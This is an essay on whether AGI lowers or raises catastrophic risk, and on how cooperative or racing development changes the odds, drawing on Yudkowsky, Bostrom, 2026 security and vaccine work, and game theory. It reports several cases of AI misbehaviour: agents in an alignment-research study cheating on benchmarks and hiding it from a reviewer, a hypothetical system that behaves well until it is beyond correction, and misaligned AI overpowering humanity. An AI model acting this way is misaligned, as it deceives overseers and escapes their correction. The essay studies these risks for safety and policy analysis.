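# Artificial general intelligence as both remedy and source of catastrophic risk: how cooperative or competitive development changes the odds

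## The double claim about advanced AI and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, philosophers and AI researchers have argued that AGI could help humanity survive other dangers, such as pandemics and wars, but could also destroy humanity. Many add that which outcome is more likely depends partly on how people build it. The companies and states that develop the most capable AI may accept common limits on risk, or each may try to build AGI first because being first is worth so much.

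### The basic terms

One AGI system could draft a contract, repair the software of a power grid and plan a vaccine trial without separate training for each job. A superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in virtually every field, so it would plan better than the best generals and play chess better than the best players. The gap between the two may be short, since AI research is a cognitive task that an AGI could do.

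Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a global scale, including human extinction. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would count, even though humanity would survive.

Hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Astronomers can use past impacts to estimate the small annual probability of an asteroid strike. If a hazard *h* stays constant, the chance of catastrophe within *T* years is 1 − e^(−*hT*), so a hazard of 0.1% a year gives about a 9.5% chance over a century. No such statistics exist for estimating *h* for AI. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008) and thought it was a reason for more worry.

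EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with distinguishing two kinds of risk. A state risk accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. In the entry's example, an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from making a transition, and its size is largely independent of how long the transition takes. The entry gives the arrival of advanced AI as perhaps the clearest case. A state risk gives people a reason to get out of the situation soon, while a step risk creates no presumption in favor of hurrying or waiting.

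Nuclear war is a state risk for as long as the arsenals exist, but some dangers don't fit a single category. AI could be a step risk at first and then create a state risk, if several rival powers came through the transition with powerful AI directed against one another.

### Three propositions

The double claim, with the addition about how people build the technology, comes to this:

1. Advanced AI could lower other catastrophic risks.
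2. Advanced AI could itself cause a catastrophe.
3. The conditions of its development affect which of these happens.

The hope and the fear are compatible, as a made-up example shows. Suppose all other hazards together come to 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% over the next century. An AGI that arrived today and removed all of them would improve the odds of surviving the century if the transition carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, but would make them much worse if that chance were 20%. So whether AGI counts as a remedy depends on the size of this step risk, and the claim about conditions is that people can change it.

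Published estimates give little reason to hope that the trade is already a good one. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) reports a forecasting study by Karger and colleagues in which superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, against 0.074% for nuclear technology. AI experts gave 3.0% for AI, and nuclear experts gave 0.55% for nuclear technology. In both comparisons, the estimated risk from AI is roughly five times the risk from nuclear technology, and estimates for the other threats in the study were lower still.

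Taken at face value, these numbers imply that an AGI that eliminated the risk of nuclear extinction but left its own risk unchanged would raise the total risk of extinction. But the numbers cover only extinction, and much of what AGI might prevent, such as a pandemic that kills a billion people, falls short of that. The nuclear forecasts were also made for a world that already has advanced AI, so they do not isolate the risk that AI could remove. The forecasts are also several years old, which is a long time in this field. Despite these doubts, I think the numbers still reflect how the forecasters ranked the risks, and they did not regard AI as a small risk to accept for relief from larger ones.

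Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defense research agency, argues more generally that too much caution about technology may lead a civilization to forgo an invention it needs to avert a calamity. But if it keeps adopting inventions that each have a small chance of destroying it, one eventually will.

"Catastrophe" also covers more than one event. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, describes potential benefits, including longer healthy lives, material abundance and better tools for cooperation, alongside several distinct dangers. An AI whose goals diverge from human ones might overpower humanity, the people who control a superintelligence might themselves take over, or new weapons might spread. Any account of how the conditions of development affect risk needs to treat these dangers separately, because a measure that makes losing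 control of AI less likely may not affect who ends up in charge.

### From Good to Yudkowsky

The hopeful half of the claim came first. The mathematician I. J. Good opened a 1965 paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and would therefore set off an "intelligence explosion" of successive improvements. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. According to a Gizmodo article, writers on AI constantly quote the passage about the explosion but nearly always leave out the opening sentence.

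Good later reversed this view. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, Good came to think the word "survival" should be replaced with "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by the machines. Good expressed all the parts of the later argument but never put them together in one place.

In a chapter drafted in 2006 for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky argues that people underestimate both the good and the harm an AI might do because they misjudge the scale of intelligence. When they hear the word "intelligence", they think of the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein, which is tiny compared with the gap that matters, between humans and other animals. In his view, an AI far above the human range, with safe goals and fast tools for building things at the molecular scale, could abolish disease in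 general, including cancer.

The chapter then argues that, other things being equal, it is better to face AI before molecular nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom, which looked in 2006 like a serious future danger. Yudkowsky reasoned that "Friendly AI", AI that reliably has a good effect on humanity, would help people manage nanotechnology. He thought nanotechnology would do nothing to make AI friendly and might make unsafe AI easier to build by supplying enormous computers. People who got through nanotechnology first would also still have to face AI.

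This is the strongest early statement of the view that AI is a remedy, and it depends heavily on the condition "other things being equal". The argument shows that one success is more useful than another, but not that an early attempt at AI is as likely to succeed as a later one. If extra years of safety work raise the odds much, the preferred order could reverse.

Yudkowsky distinguishes making an AI work from making it friendly. Faster computers help with the first, because they let engineers get results by brute force from methods they barely understand, but there is no obvious reason why they should help with the second. The danger he describes is that researchers will build an AI that works but isn't friendly. They could do this without malice, just by wrongly believing that their system is safe.

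The chapter's example is a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to make that happiness their goal. While such a system is weak, it can only produce smiles by doing things people like. Once it is powerful enough, it might satisfy the same trained criterion by filling the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Testing during development would not reveal the problem, since the system would behave well right up to the point where its makers could no longer correct it. (Hibbard disputed the analogy on which Yudkowsky built the criticism.)

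The speed of improvement also matters. Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to the chain reaction in a nuclear pile. If each improvement triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average, the process dies away, but at 1.0006 it grows without outside help. A small design change could therefore turn slow progress into a sudden jump, and people might get no warning that they were near the threshold.

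Yudkowsky sorted strategies by whether they need cooperation from everyone, from a majority, or from only one competent group. Common rules among most AI researchers can work if a single defector cannot do worldwide damage. They fail if the first AI past some threshold settles the future for everybody, since one careless project could then do that damage. In that situation, Yudkowsky wrote, someone has to get friendliness right at the first attempt, "before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard." Although this describes a race, Yudkowsky did not recommend an agreement in 2008, because a hundred million dollars for one careful team seemed far easier to obtain than a worldwide political change.

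Yudkowsky has since become more pessimistic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current understanding or methods. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this case. In Lawfare's summary, they argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, and that these may not be the things its developers intended, much as evolution selected humans for reproduction and produced a taste for ice cream. A *Book Review* on the forum GreaterWrong accepts the thesis if "probably" is added before "dies".

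Even this bleak version is limited to present conditions and current techniques. If the result were the same under all conditions, cooperating instead of competing would reduce the risk only if it allowed developers not to build the AI at all.

### The 2015 report and its caveat

The double claim also appears in Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's *Global Challenges* (2015), a report for the Global Challenges Foundation on twelve risks to civilization. AI is one of the twelve, along with risks such as nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change and asteroids, but Pamlin and Armstrong write that an extremely intelligent AI "could easily combat most other risks in this report". They also think such an AI is more likely to cause extinction than any lesser disaster, because it would turn on humans only if it expected to win, and would otherwise remain a useful part of society.

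That second argument assumes an AI that is patient and judges its chances well. Pamlin and Armstrong acknowledge that people might contain an attack by an AI that had limited intelligence or was forced to act before it was ready. They also think AI would worsen at least one of the other eleven risks, because self-sustaining nanotechnology would be considerably more dangerous if an intelligence controlled it. AI can therefore increase catastrophic risk even without a dramatic loss of control.

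According to Pamlin and Armstrong, whether the outcome is good or bad depends on how much effort goes into AI safety, as opposed to simply building an AI. Rivalry could therefore matter by drawing money, talent and time away from safety. Their report lists an arms race as a route to AIs with harmful goals or poor precautions, and summarizes a 2013 race model in which teams skimp on safety to finish first. But the claim about effort is a judgment for which the chapter offers little direct evidence, and it assumes that effort would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that no amount of effort achievable at present would be.

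Pamlin and Armstrong then qualify the case for coordination. If returns to intelligence diminish, so that many AIs of different abilities coexist, the benefits of global cooperation are clear. They are less clear if the first group to produce AI gains a strong advantage from being first, because that group's decisions then matter more than the general state of international relations. Yudkowsky had already identified the same two possibilities.

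The caveat can be read as weakening the case for cooperation. If a careful group is far ahead and about to acquire a decisive lead, a treaty among everybody else would do little for safety, and a treaty that held the leader back might let someone worse catch up. The caveat can also be read as applying only to the moment of success. Whether the first group is careful may depend on how closely its rivals were pressing it in the years before. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which several actors can each go ahead alone and the least cautious of them may determine the outcome for all. A decisive first-mover advantage makes that problem worse, and it also makes the prize larger, which increases the temptation to hurry.

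Which reading fits depends mainly on how far ahead the leader is and whether winning gives it control over the losers. The 2015 report settles neither question. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that winning gives the leader that control.

### Why the question is practical in late 2026

For most of its history, this argument concerned hypothetical machines. Now AI is speeding up AI research, the first step in the feedback loop that Good imagined, and leading companies describe competitive pressure as a danger. Governments feel this pressure too. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors, and officials in a future race might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival.

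Much therefore depends on questions that the early texts raised but mostly left open. Which other catastrophes could advanced AI help prevent, and how capable would it have to be? Does rivalry make developers take risks they would otherwise refuse, or does fear for their own survival slow them down even without an agreement? How much do the number of developers and the size of the prize matter? If development slowed, would the gain in safety outweigh the other hazards people would face in the meantime? Is a state ever right to race because its rival would be worse? If developers did cooperate, what could go wrong?

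## How advanced AI could reduce other catastrophic risks

Advanced AI could lower other catastrophic risks in four main ways. It could strengthen defenses directly, such as by finding software flaws or designing vaccines. It could also improve forecasts and decisions, help rivals reach agreements and check compliance with them, and do AI safety research. In each case, there are several steps between an AI capability and a lower chance of catastrophe, and most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns the early steps.

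### Finding and repairing software flaws

Attackers break into hospitals, banks and power grids through flaws in software. AI reduces this risk only if it finds a flaw before attackers do, someone writes a fix (a patch), and the people who run the software install it.

Finding software flaws has become much easier. In March 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that an Anthropic model had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious. A month later Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave Apple, Google, Microsoft and other organizations access to a stronger, unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity across about 50 partners in the first month. Mozilla alone found and fixed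 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Another flaw, in a cryptography library called wolfSSL that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website.

Repairs have come much more slowly. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. By November 2, 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, some without outside review, and knew of patches for 629. In May, Coopersmith (2026) relayed earlier figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, with 97 of 1,596 reported flaws patched. The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500.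 Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow its reports.

Outside experts have also questioned the headline numbers. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos Preview is better than other models at this work and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reported that, among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity, who writes for the security vendor VulnCheck, still considers such models very useful for finding flaws.

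The available figures show attackers exploiting more flaws, though they should be exploiting fewer if the defense were already working. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google counted an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that disclosures in 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025, so attackers are probably exploiting a smaller share of the known flaws. The number of exploited flaws might have grown more without the repairs, but nobody can observe that. *Bugmageddon?* also lists November outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, which suggest that hurried patches are causing failures of their own.

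AI models can find software flaws, and hundreds of these flaws have been repaired, but there is no measured fall in risk yet. One reason is that attackers can use such models too. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker the company has seen with a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, that it believes AI helped to develop. According to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026), the exploit would have bypassed two-factor authentication, but the attempt failed.

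Even fixing a flaw can help attackers, because the fix draws attention to it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which leaves users less time to install the patch. However, Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) cites a VulnCheck researcher who thinks AI currently helps more with finding flaws than with exploiting them.

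Defenders have one lasting advantage over attackers, who must find another flaw each time one is fixed. If developers also check new code before release, software could become much safer than it was before AI. Anthropic expects this in the long run but warns of new risks in the interim, while flaws are found faster than they are patched.

### Detecting outbreaks and designing vaccines

Defense against pandemics involves slower steps. People have to notice an outbreak, identify the pathogen, design, test and manufacture a vaccine, and persuade others to take it.

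Metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of looking for one chosen germ, can reveal outbreaks early. CIDRAP's *Detection of a single measles infection using untargeted ultra-deep metagenomic sequencing* describes a case near Chicago in which sequencing a large municipal wastewater stream appears to have detected one infected person. Lungfish (2026), a US wastewater-monitoring project, found measles in two states before health authorities had received any report of a case. Both results concern sequencing rather than AI, which would matter most in a national system, where somebody has to pick an unfamiliar pathogen out of an enormous amount of data every day.

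Officials also have to know what a detection means. The Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) gives examples. Anthrax in the wastewater of Uvalde, Texas, would not be surprising, because the bacterium is common in the environment there. Japanese encephalitis virus in Miami would warrant an investigation. Nipah virus in Nashville would probably be a laboratory error, so officials should retest before they act.

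Computer-designed vaccines have reached human trials. NIHR's *New ‘universal vaccine’ technology could protect from future virus outbreaks* (2026) describes a British trial of a vaccine against a large group of coronaviruses, including bat viruses that might jump to people. It was the first human test of a vaccine whose active component researchers had designed entirely by computer simulation. The 39 healthy volunteers produced immune responses, but pharmaphorum's *First human trial backs AI-designed 'universal' vaccine* describes the result as "modest but variable". A trial of that size and kind can't show that a vaccine prevents disease or a pandemic.

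CIDRAP's *Artificial intelligence could usher in a new era of vaccine development* describes how the immunologist Lbachir BenMohamed used machine learning to find ten proteins that stay constant across coronaviruses. Animal studies then narrowed these to three for a vaccine. The work took about four years, and BenMohamed thinks it would have taken three times as long without AI. But Duxin Sun, who directs an AI drug-discovery institute, notes that no drug discovered through AI has yet advanced past clinical trials. Peter McCaffrey, who directs AI work at a Texas medical school, expects AI to make the laboratory bottleneck much worse, because someone still has to make each candidate and test it in mice.

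Some of that work can happen before an outbreak. *Getting ahead of pandemic threats with better, faster, AI vaccine design*, from CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, describes AI-designed antigens for H5N1 bird flu. (An antigen is the part of a vaccine that provokes the immune response.) CEPI expects that with these antigens ready, scientists could create a vaccine against a new strain within days, though they would still have to test and manufacture it.

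That delay makes the dual-use problem worse in biology than in software. A company can patch millions of machines overnight, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, and a pathogen spreads by itself. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, warns that automated research might produce powerful new weapons faster than people can build robust protections against them.

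### Forecasts, decisions and agreements

A forecast prevents harm if it is more accurate than the one people would otherwise have used, and if someone with the power to act on it does so in time.

Flu vaccine manufacturers need at least six months to make enough doses, so the World Health Organization (WHO) has to predict which strains will dominate. The second CIDRAP article describes a retrospective study, published in 2025, in which a machine-learning system called VaxSeer did better than the WHO's recommendations over ten years, both at predicting dominant strains and at choosing antigens to match them. This shows a capability, but nobody received a vaccine based on VaxSeer's advice, so the study can't show how many infections it would have prevented.

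VaxSeer also learned from 20 years of data that 166 institutions in 136 countries had collected. Wars between nuclear powers and pandemics from engineered pathogens have few or no precedents, so success with seasonal flu is weak evidence that AI could forecast them. The flu forecasts would also get worse if a country stopped sharing its data.

AI that is good at informing decision-makers might also be good at manipulating them. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio cites a study in which GPT-4 was substantially more persuasive than humans when it had access to a person's Facebook page.

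AI might also help rivals make agreements. It could search for terms that both sides prefer to conflict and help each side verify that the other complies. Verification matters because a state may refuse a treaty it would like if it expects the other side to cheat. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a state gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 20 if inspectors catch it. On average, it gains from cheating when the chance of detection is below one in three. An AI system that raised this chance from 20% to 50%, say by comparing satellite images with shipping records, would turn the expected gain from cheating into an expected loss.

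The case for this route still rests mainly on argument. Bengio, writing shortly after September 2024, points out that verification made past nuclear treaties possible, but that there was no reliable way to verify an AI treaty. He suggests that mechanisms built into AI chips could eventually provide one. AI could also help a cheater hide violations, and states may not trust an inspection system built by a rival.

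### AI research on AI safety

AI systems could reduce the danger from AI itself by doing safety research. For this to work, someone has to pose a safety problem in a form an AI can work on, the AI has to find a method that solves it, and the method has to keep working on more capable models in real use.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested how well current AI agents can reduce alignment failures in other models. An alignment failure is behavior that goes against what a model's developers or users intend, such as deception or agreeing with a user's false belief. For each of ten failures, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes, and used the score to plan the next attempt. Their best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between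 the model's starting score and a perfect score. The improvements also appeared on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods. On deception, the human proposals closed an average of 20% of the gap, while the agents' methods closed an average of 85%. The setup favored the agents because they could revise their ideas over many attempts and the humans could not. Anthropic reports a much smaller difference between the best entries, with the best AI method 20% better than the best human one.

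The most practical result came from a separate trial on a large commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of its gap, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

An earlier experiment gives a reason to worry about that. Anthropic had Claude agents study how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the performance gap between the two models for about $18,000, while two human researchers recovered 23%. But The Decoder reported that the gain disappeared in production.

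Chen and colleagues also found and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents, for instance, used benchmark data and hid this from the automated reviewer. Researchers have a fair chance of catching such cheating when an objective test decides whether a method works. They have a much smaller chance on problems such as supervising an AI more capable than its supervisors, where flawed human judgment may let errors through. Anthropic concluded from its earlier experiment that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas to designing good tests. So far, AI can reduce failures that people know how to measure, but people may not be able to measure some of the gravest ones.

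People can safely use an AI they don't trust when its work is easy to check. For example, a security firm can reproduce a software flaw the AI reports, and a clinical trial can test a vaccine no matter who designed it. But if the AI has to make thousands of quick decisions during an attack with an engineered pathogen, nobody can review them all, and people have to rely mainly on the AI's good intentions.

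### The order-of-arrival argument

Bostrom's order-of-arrival argument asks whether it's better to meet superintelligence before or after other dangerous technologies, such as engineered pathogens and molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky's case for facing AI before nanotechnology has the same structure. It runs:

1. Unless progress stops, superintelligence and the other dangerous technologies will all arrive eventually.
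2. A safe superintelligence would greatly reduce the danger from the other technologies.
3. The other technologies would do little to reduce the danger from superintelligence.
4. So if superintelligence comes first, humanity faces one great danger and then has help with the rest. If it comes last, humanity faces each of the others unaided and then superintelligence as well.

Let *a* be the chance that the arrival of superintelligence causes a catastrophe. Let *s* be the chance that the other technologies cause one if people manage them alone, and *r* the smaller chance that they cause one if a safe superintelligence helps. If superintelligence comes first, humanity avoids catastrophe with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*). If it comes last, the probability is (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*). With *a* at 20%, *s* at 10% and *r* at 1%, these probabilities are 79.2% and 72%, so it's better for superintelligence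 to come first.

Like Yudkowsky's version, this assumes that *a* is the same in both cases. If people used the extra time to bring the danger from superintelligence below 12%, it would be better for it to come last. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a similar rule for delay, which tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of the others, and to raise it if the risk from AI is comparatively low. (Delay also postpones the benefits, and Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* describes a 2026 paper in which Bostrom weighs that cost.)

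The first premise is plausible but not certain, because governments might impose a lasting ban on a dangerous technology. Even a temporary ban would help if it held until defenses were ready.

The second premise assumes that the superintelligence is safe, and it depends on more than intelligence. A superintelligence might design a vaccine in an hour, but people would still have to make it and take it. To stop a small group from releasing a pathogen, whoever controlled the superintelligence might have to watch every laboratory in the world. Such surveillance could work, but it would give them enormous power over everyone else, which Bengio treats as a major danger in its own right.

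The third premise has partial exceptions. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests that enhancing human cognition could lower the risk from AI. AI systems well short of superintelligence already help with safety research, at least on problems with clear tests.

Tools short of superintelligence also help with other dangers, so "unaided" in the conclusion is wrong. VaxSeer does a single job, and sequencing wastewater doesn't require AGI. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, so narrow tools may not be enough for every defense, but it isn't a superintelligence. People can therefore get some protection from pandemics without taking the whole risk of superintelligence. They might still lack a defense against dangers that move too fast, or are too novel, for people with such tools to handle.

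Advanced AI may also not arrive as neatly ahead of the other dangers as the argument assumes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of progress into a decade. The last century produced penicillin and the theory of computation, but also biological weapons and the atomic bomb. An AI that can speed up weapons research might well arrive before one that people can trust to run their defenses. In that case, developing AI first would bring the other dangers forward, before AI could help humanity meet them. This seems to be the most damaging objection, because it applies even if the eventual superintelligence is safe.

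### Building the protective technologies first

If the order in which technologies arrive matters, people can try to change it. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. People can ask which uses of AI should come first without deciding whether AI as a whole is good or bad.

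To guard against pandemics, IFP, a US think tank, wants the federal government to spend up to $100 million a year on a national metagenomic surveillance system. The system would publish its data within one or two days, much as the weather service publishes radar data. Bengio similarly wants to share worldwide the methods for evaluating AI risks and building technical guardrails, but not work that mainly increases capabilities. He concedes that the two overlap, since an AI that predicts harm better is also more capable.

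Protective and dangerous uses of AI are hardest to separate in software security, because defenders and attackers both benefit from the ability to find flaws. Developers can still control who uses that ability first. Project Glasswing gave defenders access to Mythos Preview before the public, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organizations would join.

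Competition speeds up some of this protective work because companies want to sell security tools. Google and Microsoft also joined a competitor's program, presumably because they have a lot of software to protect. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool to its business customers, users of Claude Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws. Open-source maintainers had by then patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference to businesses fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

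That contrast suggests that competition will underfund protections that mostly benefit people other than those paying for them. A company will pay to fix its own systems, but it has little reason to pay for wastewater monitoring in another city or a vaccine against a disease that doesn't yet exist. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that existing incentives don't necessarily favor work on the most serious risks from AI, and it estimates that only a few thousand people do such work. Public money can fill gaps like these, and IFP is asking for it.

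Competition also shortens the head start that defenders get. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of models like Mythos Preview, and that many companies would soon have equally capable models. A developer can give defenders access first, but the length of that head start depends on when rivals release comparable models.

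## What makes development cooperative or competitive

An AI company may share safety research with a rival while competing with it for customers and hurrying to build AGI first. "Cooperative" and "competitive" each cover several features of a development environment, and people can change one feature without changing the others.

### The features of a development environment

Five features matter most:

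- The number of developers near the front. Distant followers put little pressure on a leader.
- Enmity, which is how much worse a developer finds a rival's safe success than its own. A developer with no enmity would be just as happy for a rival to build safe AGI.
- What developers know about one another. A developer that learns its rival is close behind may hurry, while one that learns its rival is testing thoroughly may feel able to do the same.
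- The first-mover prize, the extra profit or power a developer expects from arriving before its rivals.
- Whether common rules bind, meaning that someone can detect a breach and punish it.

AI developers have more reason to trade safety for speed when being first is more valuable. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describe where a first-mover advantage could come from. The first company can patent its methods or keep them secret, acquire scarce hardware and talent, and win customers who then find it hard to switch. But later companies can benefit from the leader's research and learn more about the market before they enter it, and some business scholars think that late movers often do better. The paper therefore presents its analysis as a study of pessimistic scenarios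 in which being first is at least moderately valuable.

Development may also be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead of one another rather than reach a particular endpoint. Companies still benefit from speed when the gap between them is small, but a leader that is far ahead has less to gain from cutting safety.

People who praise competition in AI often mean competition for customers. OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. These are good reasons to want several companies selling AI, but much weaker reasons to want a race to superintelligence, because a winner that gained lasting control over the losers would leave people with less choice and more concentrated power.

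Companies can also compete by being safer, which may attract customers, or by testing less, which may save time. When Askell and colleagues say that companies "cooperate", they mean only that each keeps investing an acceptable amount in responsible development. The companies can still compete as hard as they like on research and products, much as aircraft makers compete for orders while meeting the same safety standards.

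Companies in a price war also fail to cooperate, but their customers benefit. When companies compete by cutting safety, much of the harm falls on people who neither make nor buy the product, as with pollution.

### The collective action problem

In a collective action problem, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting. Askell and colleagues describe a game between two developers, each of which is either careful or careless. They use letters for the payoffs, but the numbers below are made up. Each cell gives Developer 1's payoff and then Developer 2's, adjusted for the chance of an accident.

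| | Developer 2 is careful | Developer 2 is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 is careful | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| Developer 1 is careless | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Developer 2 is careful, Developer 1 gets 6 for being careful and 8 for being careless, since cutting safety makes it more likely to reach AGI first. If Developer 2 is careless, Developer 1 gets 0 for being careful and 2 for being careless. Developer 1 therefore does better by being careless, whatever Developer 2 does. Developer 2 is in the same position, so both are careless. Because both speed up, neither gains on the other, and each gets 2 instead of the 6 it would have got if both had been careful.

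Let *a* be Developer 1's payoff if both are careful, *b* if only Developer 1 is careful, *c* if only Developer 1 is careless, and *d* if both are careless. If Developer 1 thinks that Developer 2 will be careful with probability *p*, then it should be careful when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

With the numbers in the table, the left side is 6*p* and the right side is 6*p* + 2. The right side is always larger, so Developer 1 should be careless even if it trusts Developer 2 completely.

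Trust starts to matter if the payoffs change. Suppose customers leave a careless developer when they can buy from a careful one, and this lowers the careless developer's payoff by 3. Then *c* falls from 8 to 5, but *d* stays at 2, because customers have no careful developer to turn to. Developer 1 should now be careful if 6*p* > 3*p* + 2, that is, if *p* is above two-thirds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will.

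### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely. One is a belief about the other developer, and the other four are payoffs. Starting from the stag hunt, a change of one point in any of the payoffs has this effect:

| Condition | What changes | How likely the rival must be to be careful |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Nothing | 67% |
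| High trust | *p* rises, say from 60% to 70% | 67%, which *p* now exceeds |
| Shared upside | *a* rises from 6 to 7 | 50% |
| Low exposure | *b* rises from 0 to 1 | 50% |
| Low advantage | *c* falls from 5 to 4 | 50% |
| Shared downside | *d* falls from 2 to 1 | 50% |

(The four changes in payoff have equal effects only because of these particular numbers.)

Developers all gain more from being careful if, for example, customers pay more for AI once the whole industry has a good safety record. If developers agree in advance to share the profits from advanced AI, a careful developer that comes second loses less. A penalty for undercutting a careful rival reduces the gain from doing so.

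Developers are more likely to cooperate when the shared downside is larger, meaning that they would all lose more if they were all careless. Nobody should make accidents more harmful to encourage cooperation, but showing developers that they have underestimated the danger of a race has the same effect, because their choices depend on the payoffs they expect.

A binding rule can lower both payoffs for carelessness at once. In the original game, a fine of 3 for carelessness would reduce *c* from 8 to 5 and *d* from 2 to −1. Each developer would then do better by being careful, whether the other was careful (6 against 5) or careless (0 against −1), so neither would need to trust the other.

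Drug companies, like AI developers, gain from reaching the market early, but they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers penalize companies for their failures. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI because customers can't easily judge the safety of a complex model, its developers may not understand it well, and many of the victims of a failure may be bystanders. The threat of a lawsuit also deters much less if the damage is larger than the company could pay.

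The game leaves out some reasons for hope. Real developers deal with one another repeatedly, so each can reward care and retaliate against carelessness. However, this works less well if AI progress is so fast that one company could get far ahead, because there might be no later round in which to retaliate. The game also assumes that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues don't believe this, and they warn that treating companies as if it were true can make it true.

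A more serious problem is that the game assumes developers choose to be careless. As Yudkowsky pointed out, a company may instead wrongly believe its system is safe, and a better payoff for being careful won't correct that mistake. There may also be no clear line between careful and careless, in which case two developers could each sincerely accuse the other of breaking an agreement.

### What companies could do

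Askell and colleagues recommend four strategies for encouraging cooperation. Companies can correct false beliefs, such as thinking their interests conflict more than they do. They can do safety research together, which makes it easier for everyone to be careful and shows each company what the others are working on. They can open their work to outside scrutiny, for instance by explaining release decisions or paying people who find flaws. Companies, governments and others can also reward high safety standards, perhaps with early access to the newest computer chips.

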